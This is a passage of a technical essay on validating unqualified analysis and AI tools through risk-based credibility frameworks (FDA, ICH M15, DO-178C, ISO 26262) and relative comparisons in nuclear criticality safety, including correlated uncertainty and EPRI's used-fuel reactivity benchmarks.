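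Drug B is an injection sold in multidose vials. An AI system would check images of every vial for the correct fill level, and the manufacturer would also measure the volume in a sample from each batch. The consequence of an error is again high, but because of the sampling the FDA rates the AI system's influence as low, which brings the risk down to medium.

If the evidence for a model is too weak, the company can do more validation, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or drop or revise the proposed use. It can also add other kinds of evidence, so that the decision relies less on the model and the model needs less proof.

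The AI guidance has not taken effect. FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and the federal guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The final version might have a different title, since FDA (2026) now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" under an executive order.

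A guideline called M15, from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation across countries, applies the approach to drug modelling generally. Its framework also covers the question of interest, the context of use, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists M15 as final from 3 June 2026.

### Using a tool that the FDA has not qualified

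The FDA also qualifies tools for a stated context of use, through separate programmes for drugs and devices. Qualification spares each company from making the case again, as a topical report approved by the NRC does. It is voluntary, and a company with one product may find it easier to defend the tool within its own application.

If the tool is unqualified, the company has to provide the evidence that qualification would have supplied. For a device simulation, Pathmanathan recommends a self-contained report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results. The report describes the device and the model, and states the question, the context of use and the risk rating. It gives the goal, method and result for each piece of evidence. It also discusses the limitations and gives reasons why the evidence is adequate for the decision.

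Under the 2025 draft, a company using an AI model should also describe the training data and how it kept the test data separate. It should report the model's performance with confidence intervals and explain any departures from its plan. If a person will act on the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together. The FDA may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, and for more than all of this for a high-risk one.

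All of this is guidance, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's arrangement is closest to the nuclear route in which NRC staff judge an unapproved tool as part of a single licence request.

### When a tool needs no qualification at all

Aviation and car manufacturers face a related problem with the software they use to build and check other software. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, could introduce a fault into a flight computer, and a testing program could miss one that was already there.

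The aviation rule is in DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software published by RTCA, an American standards organisation. A tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step must be qualified unless engineers verify its output as the standard requires. The companion standard, DO-330, sets out the qualification work for five levels, with level 1 the most demanding. The level depends on what the tool does and on the worst effect that a failure of the airborne software could have.

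| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool's output becomes part of the airborne software | Tool checks the software, and its result justifies reducing other work | Tool only checks the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Hazardous | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Minor | 4 | 5 | 5 |

For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 uses two ratings to decide how much proof a tool needs. Tool impact is whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. Tool error detection is how confident the manufacturer can be that other measures would prevent or catch the malfunction. Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

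| Could the tool introduce or miss a safety-related error? | High confidence that other measures would prevent or catch it | Medium confidence | Low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more proof. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the manufacturer can use evidence from past use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, or proof that the developer followed a safety standard. The choice depends partly on the hazard, and for the most dangerous failures ISO 26262 favours validation or development under a safety standard.

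Suppose a program writes the code for a car's brakes, and engineers thoroughly test every version of that code against the original design. The program could introduce a dangerous error, but the tests would very probably catch it, so the program is at TCL1. If the engineers stop testing because the program has always worked, the program moves to TCL3 even though it hasn't changed.

### Who rates the tool, and what happens when other evidence disappears

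Under all these schemes, the amount of proof required depends on how much harm an error could cause and whether something other than the tool would stop it. The second is easier to misjudge, because the evidence may be weaker than it looks or may not last.

The licensee usually makes that judgement first, and a lower rating saves it work. ISO 26262 tells manufacturers to choose the cautious rating when they are unsure. The FDA's draft says that rating the risk takes expertise and judgement from both the company and the agency, and it strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating early. Early discussion helps, but an agency may find it hard to challenge the rating if it sees only the company's account of the other evidence. A useful check is to remove the tool's output from the submission and see whether the remaining evidence would still justify the decision. If it wouldn't, the tool's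 influence is high, even if the licensee has attached many other studies.

Even a genuine second check may miss the errors that matter. In the Drug B example, suppose the manufacturer measures 50 randomly chosen vials from a very large batch. If one vial in ten is underfilled, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one underfilled vial. If one in a thousand is underfilled, the chance falls to about 5%. Sampling therefore reliably catches a fault that affects the whole production line but usually misses occasional bad vials, against which the AI system is almost the only protection. The FDA's low rating for the tool's influence is reasonable for the first kind of error but too low for the second. Rating influence separately for each important type of error would be safer.

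Supporting evidence can also become the only evidence after the regulator has accepted it. A manufacturer might reduce its sampling to save money, or a planned laboratory test might fail. The FDA draft recommends monitoring AI models over time, but it focuses on changes that affect a model's performance, and in these cases only the model's influence has grown. DO-178C directly addresses one version of this problem by moving a checking tool from level 5 to level 4 when engineers use its result to justify reducing other work on the most critical software.

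According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), a drug manufacturer told FDA inspectors that it had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records. In an April 2026 warning letter, the FDA said that the company had violated manufacturing rules by failing to review the documents. Drafting with AI is a modest use if an expert checks every document, but without that check, the AI's output becomes the company's decision. The letter doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in July that the FDA's drug centre plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. That guidance may provide more detail.

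The same thing could happen with the trial fuel at Vogtle. If Southern Nuclear later wanted to fill a whole reactor with the new fuel, it could present the same comparison from the same program, but it could no longer point to the trial's small size. The safety argument would depend more on the comparison, so the program would need more proof.

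## Working out whether the tool's errors cancel

Vogtle's storage comparison was convincing partly because the results for the two fuels were so different. Most changes produce a much smaller difference, so the licensee has to work out how much of the tool's error remains after subtracting one result from the other, and whether the safety margin is large enough to cover it.

### What subtraction removes

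Suppose an analyst runs the same tool on the baseline and on the new case. Each result is the true value plus a bias plus a random error:

y₁ = k₁ + b₁ + e₁ (baseline)

y₂ = k₂ + b₂ + e₂ (new case)

In these equations, y is the tool's result, k the true value, b the bias and e the random error. The random error includes the scatter from random sampling inside the program, but more of it usually comes from uncertain inputs, such as the measured thickness of an absorbing panel. Measuring the panel again would give a slightly different thickness, and therefore a slightly different result.

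Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

y₂ − y₁ = (k₂ − k₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

The licensee wants to know the true change, k₂ − k₁. The error in the tool's estimate of that change is the difference between its biases for the two fuels. A tool that reads 0.030 low for both fuels gives the correct change. If it reads 0.030 low for the old fuel and 0.033 low for the new one, it understates an increase by 0.003.

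For the random errors, the analyst needs the variance of the difference, which is the square of its standard error:

variance of (y₂ − y₁) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two results, meaning the typical sizes of e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. At 0, they have no tendency to move together, and below 0 they tend to move in opposite directions. The last term has a minus sign because the analyst is subtracting one result from the other. *Additive or multiplicative corrections*, a worked example from measurement science, gives the general formula, which weights each input by how strongly the output responds to it. For a difference, that response is +1 for the new case and −1 for the baseline.

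If both results have the same standard error σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.5 this equals σ, so the difference is as uncertain as a single result, and at lower correlations it is more uncertain. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a standard error of 0.45σ, and 0.99 leaves 0.14σ.

### Where correlation comes from

Two results have correlated errors when part of the error has a common source. Cox and van der Veen, in *Examples of evaluating measurement uncertainty*, analyse the simplest case, in which each result contains one shared error and one error of its own. The covariance, ρσ₁σ₂ in the formula, then equals the variance of the shared error. If the two results are equally uncertain, ρ is the shared error's fraction of the total variance. For example, if each run has a standard error of 0.010 and the correlation is 0.9,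 the shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.0095 and each run's separate error has one of about 0.0032.

One of their examples uses two platinum thermometers to calibrate a third, liquid-in-glass thermometer. A laboratory calibrated both platinum thermometers against the same reference in the same bath. The reference contributes 0.0025 kelvin to the uncertainty of each, and the bath contributes 0.00098 kelvin. Drift, repeatability and other effects are separate for each thermometer. Each one's total uncertainty is about 0.0032 kelvin.

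The example concerns the average of the two readings. The shared errors raise its standard uncertainty to 0.00294 kelvin, compared with 0.00225 kelvin if they are ignored. The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.72, which reduces the uncertainty of the difference between the readings from 0.0045 kelvin to 0.0024 kelvin.

Two measurements can have equal uncertainties without sharing an error. Each platinum thermometer also has an uncertainty of 0.00162 kelvin from its own instability. These errors are unrelated, since one thermometer may have drifted up while the other drifted down, so subtracting the readings does not remove them. Likewise, a licensee can't show that two calculations share an error by pointing out that each has an uncertainty of 0.010.

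A shared source of error may also affect the two cases by different amounts. If an error in the panel thickness shifts the baseline by 0.004 and the new case by 0.008, the two shifts are perfectly correlated, but an error of 0.004 remains after subtraction. This can happen when the new storage arrangement depends more heavily on the panels than the old one.

### An example with a limit of 0.95

A hypothetical fuel change shows how much the uncertainty in a comparison depends on the correlation between the errors. A qualified program calculated the baseline k-effective as 0.930, including an allowance for its own bias and uncertainty. The licensee runs an unqualified program on the old and new fuel and finds an increase of 0.006. The licensee can justify claiming that the program's biases for the two fuels differ by at most 0.003. Each run has a standard error of 0.010, nearly all of it from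 uncertain inputs.

The licensee needs a value that the true k-effective is unlikely to exceed:

upper bound = baseline + calculated change + bias difference + 1.645 × standard error of the difference.

For errors that follow a normal distribution, the multiplier of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that the random error is larger than the allowance. The licensee adds the bias difference directly because it does not expect that difference to average out. The Nuclear Energy Institute's fuel-storage guidance similarly adds biases directly but combines independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

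With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 0.010² + 0.010² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.010 × 0.010 = 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.0045, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.0074. The upper bound is therefore 0.930 + 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.0074, or about 0.946, which is within the limit.

| Correlation | Largest bias difference | Standard error of the difference | Upper bound | Within 0.95? |
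|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.0045 | 0.946 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.0100 | 0.955 | No |
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.003 | 0.0141 | 0.962 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.0045 | 0.9504 | No, by 0.0004 |

Every row has the same fuel, program and calculated change, so the decision depends entirely on what the licensee can show about the program's errors. With a bias difference of 0.003, the change passes only if the correlation is at least 0.78. The correlation for the two thermometers, which shared a reference and a bath, would have been lower than that.

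The multiplier of 1.645 is also too low unless the licensee knows the standard error of the difference exactly. In practice the licensee estimates it from limited data, and the federal storage limits require 95% confidence as well as 95% probability. If the estimate comes from 20 measured differences, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of about 2.4, and the change in the first row passes by only 0.0003. With 10 measured differences, the multiplier is about 2.9 and the change fails, at 0.952.

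The calculation is cautious in one respect: it adds the full allowance for error in the difference to a baseline that already includes a full allowance for its own error, and the two errors are unlikely to both be at their worst. Suppose the baseline of 0.930 consists of a best estimate of 0.915 and an allowance of 0.015 for random error. If the errors in the baseline and the difference are independent, the licensee can combine 0.015 and 0.0074 as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.0167. This lowers the upper bound from 0.946 to about 0.941.

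The licensee would have to justify that independence too. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends a particular family of libraries for the measured nuclear data that such programs use, so a qualified and an unqualified program may well share the same data errors. Without evidence of independence, adding the allowances in full is safer.

Small errors need more attention in a relative comparison than in an absolute one. The Nuclear Energy Institute lets licensees treat an independent uncertainty as insignificant if it is less than 10% of the total, unless the margin is very small. It reasons that adding an uncertainty of 0.001 to a total of 0.010 raises the total only to 0.01005. But if two runs each have an uncertainty of 0.010 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference is only 0.0014. An additional independent error of 0.001 in each run raises this to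 0.0020, an increase of about 40%. An analyst who takes a list of negligible errors from an absolute analysis could therefore leave out some of the largest errors in the difference.

### When the errors do not cancel

A figure such as 0.003 for the bias difference is only an assumption until the licensee has considered how the tool's errors could differ between the two cases.

The mildest problem is a scale error, where the tool reads too low or too high by a fixed percentage. A tool that reads 20% low gives 0.008 for a true increase of 0.010. This may not matter for small changes. In the fuel example, a calculated increase of 0.006 would mean a true increase of 0.0075, and the allowance of 0.003 would cover the missing 0.0015. But if the calculated increase were 0.020, the true increase would be 0.025, and the same allowance would be too small. An allowance for a scale error should therefore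 grow with the change.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's rule for used fuel has this form. Fuel becomes less reactive as it burns, and a licensee that wants credit for this calculates how far k-effective has fallen since the fuel was fresh. The licensee may apply an uncertainty of 5% of that fall instead of formally validating the program that calculates it, provided it uses the program as earlier reactor licensing did. The uncertainty is therefore 0.005 for a fall of 0.10 and 0.015 for a fall of 0.30. The 5% figure began as engineering judgement, and an industry research institute later checked it against evidence. The check supported an uncertainty of this kind but also found a small bias, which suggests that even a well-established rule of thumb for errors in a difference needs testing.

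If the tool has a pure scale error, the licensee could compare ratios instead of differences. Suppose a change raises the expected number of leaks from 10 to 12 a year. A tool that reads 20% low gives 8 and 9.6, which understates the difference but preserves the ratio of 1.2. A tool that always reads 2 too high gives 12 and 14, so the difference is right but the 20% increase looks like 17%. The licensee needs to know which kind of error the tool has before claiming either "no more than two extra leaks" or "no more than 20% more leaks".

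The problem is more serious when the change introduces physics that the tool lacks or models badly. Suppose a plant replaces uranium fuel with a fuel that also contains plutonium. The program reads 0.005 low for uranium, and errors in its plutonium data make it read another 0.008 low for the new fuel. Only the 0.005 cancels. If k-effective actually rises by 0.006, the program reports a fall of 0.002, so a change that increases the risk appears to reduce it. The program gives no warning, because the baseline contains no plutonium and so doesn't show the error.

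Analysts who know about such a gap can add an allowance for it. NRC's *Validation of keff Calculations for Extended BWR Burnup Credit*, a 2018 report on used fuel from boiling-water reactors, does this for substances that form as fuel burns. It derives a bias from experiments similar to the fuel, then estimates extra margins for isotopes the validation does not cover. The same approach could work for a relative comparison, but a substance that appears only in the new case needs its full allowance, because nothing in the baseline cancels its error.

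Thresholds can cause errors even when the tool gets the difference exactly right. For example, a program might underestimate the temperature of water in an open tank by 4°C. The water is actually at 94°C, and a modification heats it to 101°C, so it boils. The program gives 90°C and 97°C. It correctly reports an increase of 7°C but places both temperatures below the boiling point. Any later calculation that depends on whether the tank contains steam will be wrong, possibly by a very large amount.

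A comparison can also miss a peak between the conditions compared. In a new-fuel rack, for example, k-effective can be highest in mist or foam, which a comparison of dry and flooded racks would leave out. Which of two fuels has the higher k-effective can also depend on the condition. Suppose the old fuel has a k-effective of 0.920 when flooded and 0.970 in mist, while the new fuel has 0.918 and 0.982. A licensee that compares them only in the flooded rack would conclude that the new fuel is slightly safer, although it exceeds the limit of 0.98 in mist.

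Similarly, boiling-water reactor fuel often contains an absorber that burns away faster than the uranium, so the fuel becomes more reactive at first and less reactive later as it burns. In pressurised-water reactors, the fuel design that is most reactive when fresh may not be the most reactive after use. The Nuclear Energy Institute tells licensees to add the difference as a bias when no single design is the most reactive throughout. For pool temperature, it recommends calculating k-effective at intermediate values as well as the two extremes, to check that it rises or falls steadily between them. A relative comparison needs the same check across all the conditions in which the licensee will rely on it.

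An instrument cannot show a change that occurs entirely above its ceiling or below its floor. Suppose a radiation detector cannot count more than 1,000 particles a second. If the true rate rises from 1,200 to 1,500, the detector shows 1,000 both times and the calculated change is zero. Because the readings hardly vary, standard errors estimated from repeated readings will also be close to zero, and the formula will give a very narrow range around the wrong answer. Similarly, a badge that cannot detect a radiation dose below 0.10 millisieverts cannot show that a worker's dose has risen fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.08. An AI benchmark has the same defect when two models both answer nearly every question correctly.

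Tuning a tool to match the baseline can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose a program calculates k-effective 0.008 too low for both the old and new storage arrangements, so the calculated difference is exact. The analyst corrects the result for the old arrangement by weakening the absorbing panels in the model, which raises k-effective by 0.008. The new arrangement has half as many panels, and the same adjustment raises its k-effective by only 0.004. The program's result is now exact for the old arrangement but still 0.004 too low for the new one, so it understates the change by 0.004.

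The analyst in this example corrected for weak panels, but the error had a different cause. If the panels really had been weaker than the model assumed, the adjustment would have improved both results. The ACRS described a real adjustment of this sort, a fivefold change to a friction term. An adjustment that large suggests that the program's physics is wrong somewhere, and there is little reason to expect the same factor to work after the plant changes. A licensee should therefore disclose any tuning and not count agreement with the baseline as evidence about the new case.

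### Adding the difference to a baseline

Even when the errors cancel, the comparison gives only the change in k-effective. To show that k-effective stays below 0.95, the licensee has to add that change to a baseline established by other means.

Suppose the unqualified program in the fuel example gave 0.900 for the old fuel and 0.906 for the new. If both results are 0.030 too low, the error cancels in the difference, so the increase of 0.006 is correct even though neither result is. A licensee that started from the program's value of 0.900 would calculate an upper bound of 0.916 in the favourable case and claim a margin of 0.034. The true baseline is 0.930, so the actual margin is about 0.004.

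As under 10 CFR 50.59, the licensee has to use the same program for both terms of the difference, here the unqualified one. Only the baseline comes from the qualified program.

Laboratories use the same arrangement to calibrate weights. In another example from Cox and van der Veen, a laboratory compares an unknown 10-kilogram weight with a standard one on the same balance. The standard has a certified mass of 10,000.005 grams, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0225 grams. In three comparisons, the unknown weight is heavier by an average of 0.020 grams. After allowing for small effects such as the buoyancy of air, the laboratory obtains a mass of 10,000.025 grams for the unknown weight, with a standard uncertainty of 0.029 grams.

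The equation for this result has no term for a constant error in the balance, so the answer would be the same even if the balance read a gram too high. But an error of a gram in the standard weight's certificate would make the answer wrong by a gram. The standard weight is also the largest source of uncertainty, and even a perfect balance could not bring the total below 0.0225 grams. For a licensee, improving the unqualified tool eventually stops helping, because the absolute conclusion can never be more certain than the baseline.

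### Showing the correlation

In the fuel example, the correlation made the difference between an upper bound of 0.946 and one of 0.962, so the licensee has to support the correlation's value with evidence. Under the standard vocabulary of JCGM, an international committee on measurement guides, analysts must take covariances into account when inputs are correlated. Cox and van der Veen complain that people often omit them, and point out that omitting a covariance is equivalent to setting it to zero, which itself needs justification.

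For a relative comparison, assuming zero correlation between the errors is usually cautious. If the true correlation is positive, this assumption overstates the uncertainty of a difference, although it understates the uncertainty of an average, as in the thermometer example. A licensee with a large margin could therefore assume independent errors and not have to argue that they cancel. This is unsafe only if the errors could move in opposite directions. For example, if the model's water is slightly too dense, k-effective may come out too high in a rack that has less water than the most reactive amount, and too low in a rack that has more. With a correlation of −0.5, the upper bound in the fuel example would be about 0.967.

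A licensee that needs a high correlation can estimate it by listing the sources of error and calculating how strongly each case responds to each source. More directly, it can choose a plausible value for every uncertain input, run both cases with those values, and record the difference. After several hundred repetitions with new values each time, the spread of the differences gives the standard error of the difference without a separate estimate of ρ. Cox and van der Veen note that this sampling accounts for dependencies automatically, as long as the analyst samples related inputs together. If both cases have the same panels but the analyst chose the panel thickness separately for each run, the calculation would treat a shared error as two independent ones.

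Sampling covers only the uncertainties that the analyst puts in. It can vary the panel thickness, but it can't supply missing physics or reveal that someone tuned the program to the baseline. It may therefore show a correlation of 0.99 even when the biases differ by 0.010. To find out whether the biases are similar, the licensee needs measurements. Marshall, Greene and colleagues (2025) write in *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* that the measurements must come from physical systems "neutronically similar" to those in the safety analysis. For a relative comparison, that means systems similar to both the baseline and the new case.

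## Validating the comparison

A licensee that wants to add a calculated change to an accepted baseline has to show that the tool calculates changes correctly. Ordinary validation reports don't show this because they list the tool's error for each case separately. The licensee therefore needs to test the tool on differences between cases.

A relative comparison can be validated in five steps: running the baseline against itself, running a pair of cases whose true difference is known, varying the inputs that differ between the baseline and the new case, repeating the comparison with an independent tool, and stating the range of conditions the evidence covers. Nuclear guidance already calls for most of these steps when a licensee validates a program for absolute calculations, though the sequence itself is not official.

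### Five checks on a difference

To run the baseline against itself, the analyst enters the same case twice, as if the second copy were the new case, and subtracts. The answer should be zero apart from random scatter. If each result has a standard error of 0.0002, the difference has a standard error of about 0.0003. A difference of 0.0015 would be five times as large, and would suggest that something other than the fuel had changed between the runs, such as a setting or a data file. The check is stricter if a second analyst builds the second copy from the original drawings, since it then also picks up differences between users. (Testing one AI model twice serves the same purpose.)

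Passing this check proves little because any bias cancels exactly when the two cases are identical. A program with badly wrong physics would pass, and so would one that ignores its input.

Laboratory experiments provide pairs of systems whose true difference in k-effective is known. In a critical experiment, k-effective is 1.0 whatever the fuel, because the experimenters adjust the system until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The true difference between an experiment that resembles the baseline and one that resembles the new case is therefore zero, and any difference the program calculates estimates the difference between its biases. A program that gives 0.997 for uranium fuel and 0.993 for fuel containing plutonium has a bias difference of about 0.004, which the licensee can use directly in its upper bound.

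The Nuclear Energy Institute guidance comes close to this. Applicants calculate the program's bias with experiments on fresh uranium fuel alone, then again after adding experiments on mixed uranium-plutonium fuel and a French series relevant to used fuel. They apply the uranium-only bias to fresh fuel and the combined bias to used fuel. Under the guidance, applicants should also use experiments from several facilities, which is especially important when estimating a difference in bias. If all the uranium experiments came from one laboratory and all the plutonium experiments from another, a measurement error at either laboratory would look like a difference in the program's bias.

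A program that returned 1.0 for every input would match every critical experiment. The licensee therefore also needs a pair of experiments whose true difference is not zero, preferably a difference about as large as the change it wants to claim. The measurements must be precise enough too, because if each experiment has an independent uncertainty of 0.002, a single pair cannot show that the program's biases agree to within 0.001.

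Varying the inputs shows whether the program's error depends on what differs in the new case. The analyst moves each input in steps from its baseline value to its new value and compares the results with measurements where they exist. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants applicants to test, at a minimum, whether the bias changes with enrichment and neutron energy. For example, the bias might shift by 0.001 when enrichment rises from 4% to 5%. But several inputs often change together from one experiment to the next, so what looks like an effect of rod spacing may be an effect of neutron energy.

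Inputs can also interact. The same guidance summarises a study by Westinghouse, a reactor and fuel supplier, of how fuel rods change shape in a reactor. For fuel without an absorbing coating, the analysts first varied one property at a time. The largest increases in k-effective were 0.0022 from pellet density, 0.0013 from the outer diameter of the cladding and 0.0022 from its thickness, which add up to nearly 0.006. When the analysts combined the changes that would occur by each of two points in the fuel's life, k-effective fell by about 0.001 in both cases, so adding the separate effects would have given the wrong sign.

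Varying the inputs cannot reveal physics that the program leaves out, but an independent tool may. In *Guidance on the Regulatory Requirements for Criticality Analysis of Fuel Storage*, an internal NRC memo, Kopp (1998) asks applicants to verify their main method with a second one where possible. For a relative comparison, the tools should agree on the change between the old fuel and the new one. Two programs that differ by 0.010 on each fuel but both calculate an increase of 0.003 support the claim. If they agree on the old fuel but calculate increases of 0.003 and 0.009, at least one of them is wrong about the change. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the programs may share an error.

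If an applicant's program cannot model the experiments, the Nuclear Energy Institute allows the applicant to validate another program against them and then compare its own program with that one. The comparison between the programs has to cover the enrichments, burnups, neutron energies, absorbers, boron levels and rack shapes in the safety analysis. The applicant also has to include the biases and uncertainties from both comparisons, and may need a further allowance for gaps between them.

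Finally, the licensee states which materials, arrangements and neutron energies its evidence covers. It may be able to extend a trend beyond that range, with more uncertainty where experiments are scarce. Licensees often use judgement to fill the remaining gaps. For example, few experiments represent a new-fuel rack full of mist, but the Institute recommends using the ordinary validation there if the experiments include similar neutron energies. Stating the range does not test the tool, and it offers protection only if the people making the decision compare their case with it.

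### The 5% assumption for used fuel

The 5% rule for used fuel concerns a calculated difference, the fall in k-effective as fuel burns. Burning consumes uranium-235 and creates both plutonium, which helps sustain the reaction, and many substances that absorb neutrons. The fall depends on the fuel's burnup, the energy produced per tonne of fuel, usually measured in gigawatt-days per tonne. If a program overestimates the fall, the pool looks safer than it is.

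Kopp, a senior reactor engineer at the NRC, wrote in a memo that an uncertainty of 5% of the fall was acceptable if the applicant had no other way to determine the uncertainty. He gave no data or derivation for the figure. The memo was meant for NRC reviewers, but the industry quickly adopted it, and NRC staff cited it in safety evaluations because they had no formal guidance.

Around 2009, NRC staff challenged the basis for the 5%, according to EPRI (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute's summary of its own work on the subject. The challenge could have led to a larger allowance, which would have restricted how plants could store their fuel. Researchers could test the figure by measuring the isotopes in samples of used fuel, but these measurements are difficult and fairly scarce. EPRI instead used data from working reactors, which it considered much less uncertain.

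### Testing the assumption in four reactors

Nobody can measure the k-effective of one used assembly in a running reactor, because the operators keep the whole core at 1.0. However, a core contains batches of fuel with different burnups, and each batch's share of the power depends on how reactive it is. If a program overestimates how much reactivity an old batch has lost, that batch will produce more power than the program predicts.

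*Benchmarks for Quantifying Fuel Reactivity Depletion Uncertainty*, an EPRI report by Smith, Tarves and colleagues, used this effect to infer reactivity from power. The researchers used more than 600 flux maps, each a set of reaction rates measured at many positions in a core. The maps came from 44 operating cycles, the periods between refuellings, at four reactors in the Catawba and McGuire power stations. For each batch, the researchers searched for the reactivity that brought the calculated reaction rates closest to the measured ones. This took more than eight million core simulations.

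Suppose the program calculates that a batch's k-effective has fallen by 0.300, but the best match to the map requires a fall of 0.297. The program has then overestimated the fall by 0.003, or 1%. The method depends on the program used to interpret the maps. If that program predicted the power wrongly for another reason, such as an error in the water temperature, the search could wrongly attribute the discrepancy to an error in the loss of reactivity.

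The study produced 2,856 estimates of the program's error, but they were not independent, because operators map the same batch repeatedly during a cycle. EPRI's *CASMO-5 95/95 Tolerance Limits for measured reactivity decrement biases* describes how the researchers revised their statistics after a meeting with NRC staff in June 2016. They combined all the estimates for each batch in each cycle into a single value, as if the errors were perfectly correlated, which left 270 values. The original analysis had also excluded fuel with low burnup and fuel whose reactivity had little effect on the maps. NRC staff were concerned that these exclusions might have influenced the result, so the researchers restored the data and gave less weight to the less informative points.

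The revision also reported uncertainty as a prediction interval instead of a confidence interval. A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine the program's average error, while a prediction interval shows where the error for another batch is likely to fall. At high burnup, the confidence interval was about 0.002 wide and the prediction interval about 0.009. The prediction interval is safer for a licensee, which has to cover the particular fuel in its pool and cannot rely on the average. Largely because of this change, the new uncertainty was nearly twice the original at high burnup, although it was smaller at low burnup.

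The measurements came from hot reactors at full power, but storage pools are cold, so EPRI used calculations to extend the results to pool conditions. The final figures therefore rest partly on measurement and partly on calculation. EPRI's original analysis added an uncertainty of about 0.0045 for the change from hot to cold and about 0.0026 for fuel temperature, at every burnup. The revised analysis reduced both at low burnup, on the grounds that the uncertainty in a loss of reactivity must be zero before any loss has occurred.

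The table compares the 5% assumption with the final figures, which the Nuclear Energy Institute reproduces in its guidance. The decreases in k-effective are calculated from the percentages in the guidance. The last column shows the bias that the guidance adds to preserve the NRC's safety margin.

| Burnup (gigawatt-days per tonne) | Approximate fall in k-effective | Allowance at 5% | Allowance from reactor data | Additional bias |
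|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.0057 | 0.0035 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.202 | 0.0101 | 0.0054 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.355 | 0.0177 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| 60 | 0.491 | 0.0245 | 0.0089 | 0.0026 |

Even with the additional bias, the measured allowance is only about half of Kopp's at most burnups. His judgement was therefore cautious for this fuel, although establishing that to the NRC's satisfaction took about two decades. A flat percentage also doesn't fit the data, because the measured uncertainty grows with burnup more slowly than the fall does. The uncertainty is 3.05% of the fall at 10 gigawatt-days per tonne and 1.81% at 60.

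An applicant that wants to use these figures must still validate its own programs by running them on 11 benchmark cases derived from the reactor data, with the fuel cooled for 100 hours, 5 years and 15 years. The benchmarks are in effect a set of pairs with known differences. The applicant compares each calculated fall with the measured one and treats the largest overestimate as a bias. For example, if the program calculates a fall of 0.302 where the benchmark gives 0.300, and this is its largest overestimate, the applicant adds 0.002 to k-effective.

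### The NRC's response

The staff compared the 5% with two other methods before they approved the benchmarks. *Status of Spent Fuel Pool Criticality Safety Analysis Review Guidance* (Jackson, 2016) reported that the 5% seemed conservative compared with EPRI's proposed method. It was comparable to the result of a separate method, developed for the NRC, for validating the program's predictions of the isotopes in used fuel. Neither comparison suggested that the 5% was too small.

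Approval still took several years and, by EPRI's count, more than 20 public meetings, several rounds of written questions and two audits. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Topical Report* (July 2019) concluded that, subject to stated limitations, the work provided "sufficient technical basis" for determining the bias and uncertainty of programs that calculate how fuel burns. The NRC later endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, which lets licensees validate their programs against the benchmarks instead of using the 5% rule.

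EPRI reports that NRC review fees for comparable applications then fell from about $1.5 million to $0.5 million, and that one plant owner received no technical questions after receiving more than 90 on an earlier application. These examples come from a document promoting EPRI's research, and a new checklist for applicants probably accounts for some of the improvement. Still, they suggest that a shared validation can spare each licensee from arguing the same point again.

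The evidence is less direct for boiling-water reactors because all four reactors in the study were pressurised-water reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that the 5% is reasonable for both types because they use similar fuel and ordinary water. It also describes a test in which the analyst predicts the control-rod positions at which a cold reactor will start up and compares them with the actual positions. A cold reactor resembles a storage pool more closely than a hot one does, but its k-effective depends on fuel of many ages, which makes the error for any one batch hard to isolate. Jackson also notes that specialists have not universally accepted such data for this purpose.

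### When used fuel stands in for fresh fuel

Analysts in the same field also often replaced used fuel in their models with imaginary fresh fuel. Used fuel contains hundreds of isotopes, which older computers struggled to track, so this shortcut made the rest of the safety analysis much easier. It could hardly fail a check on k-effective, because analysts chose a low enrichment for the fresh fuel that gave the same k-effective as the used fuel.

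Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A Critical Review of the Practice of Equating the Reactivity*, a report published for the NRC in 2000, tested whether the substitution still worked when storage conditions changed. Its main example was fuel with an initial enrichment of 4.5% and a burnup of 33 gigawatt-days per tonne. In a rack with absorbing panels and pure water, this fuel was equivalent to fresh fuel enriched to about 1.81%. The two models gave k-effective values of 0.9277 and 0.9276. The researchers noted that this check should not have been necessary, because they had chosen the enrichment to make the values equal. The agreement therefore provided little information about whether the substitution was valid.

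They then added boron to the water, which pressurised-water reactor pools normally contain.

| Boron (parts per million) | Actual used fuel | Equivalent fresh fuel | Underestimate of k-effective |
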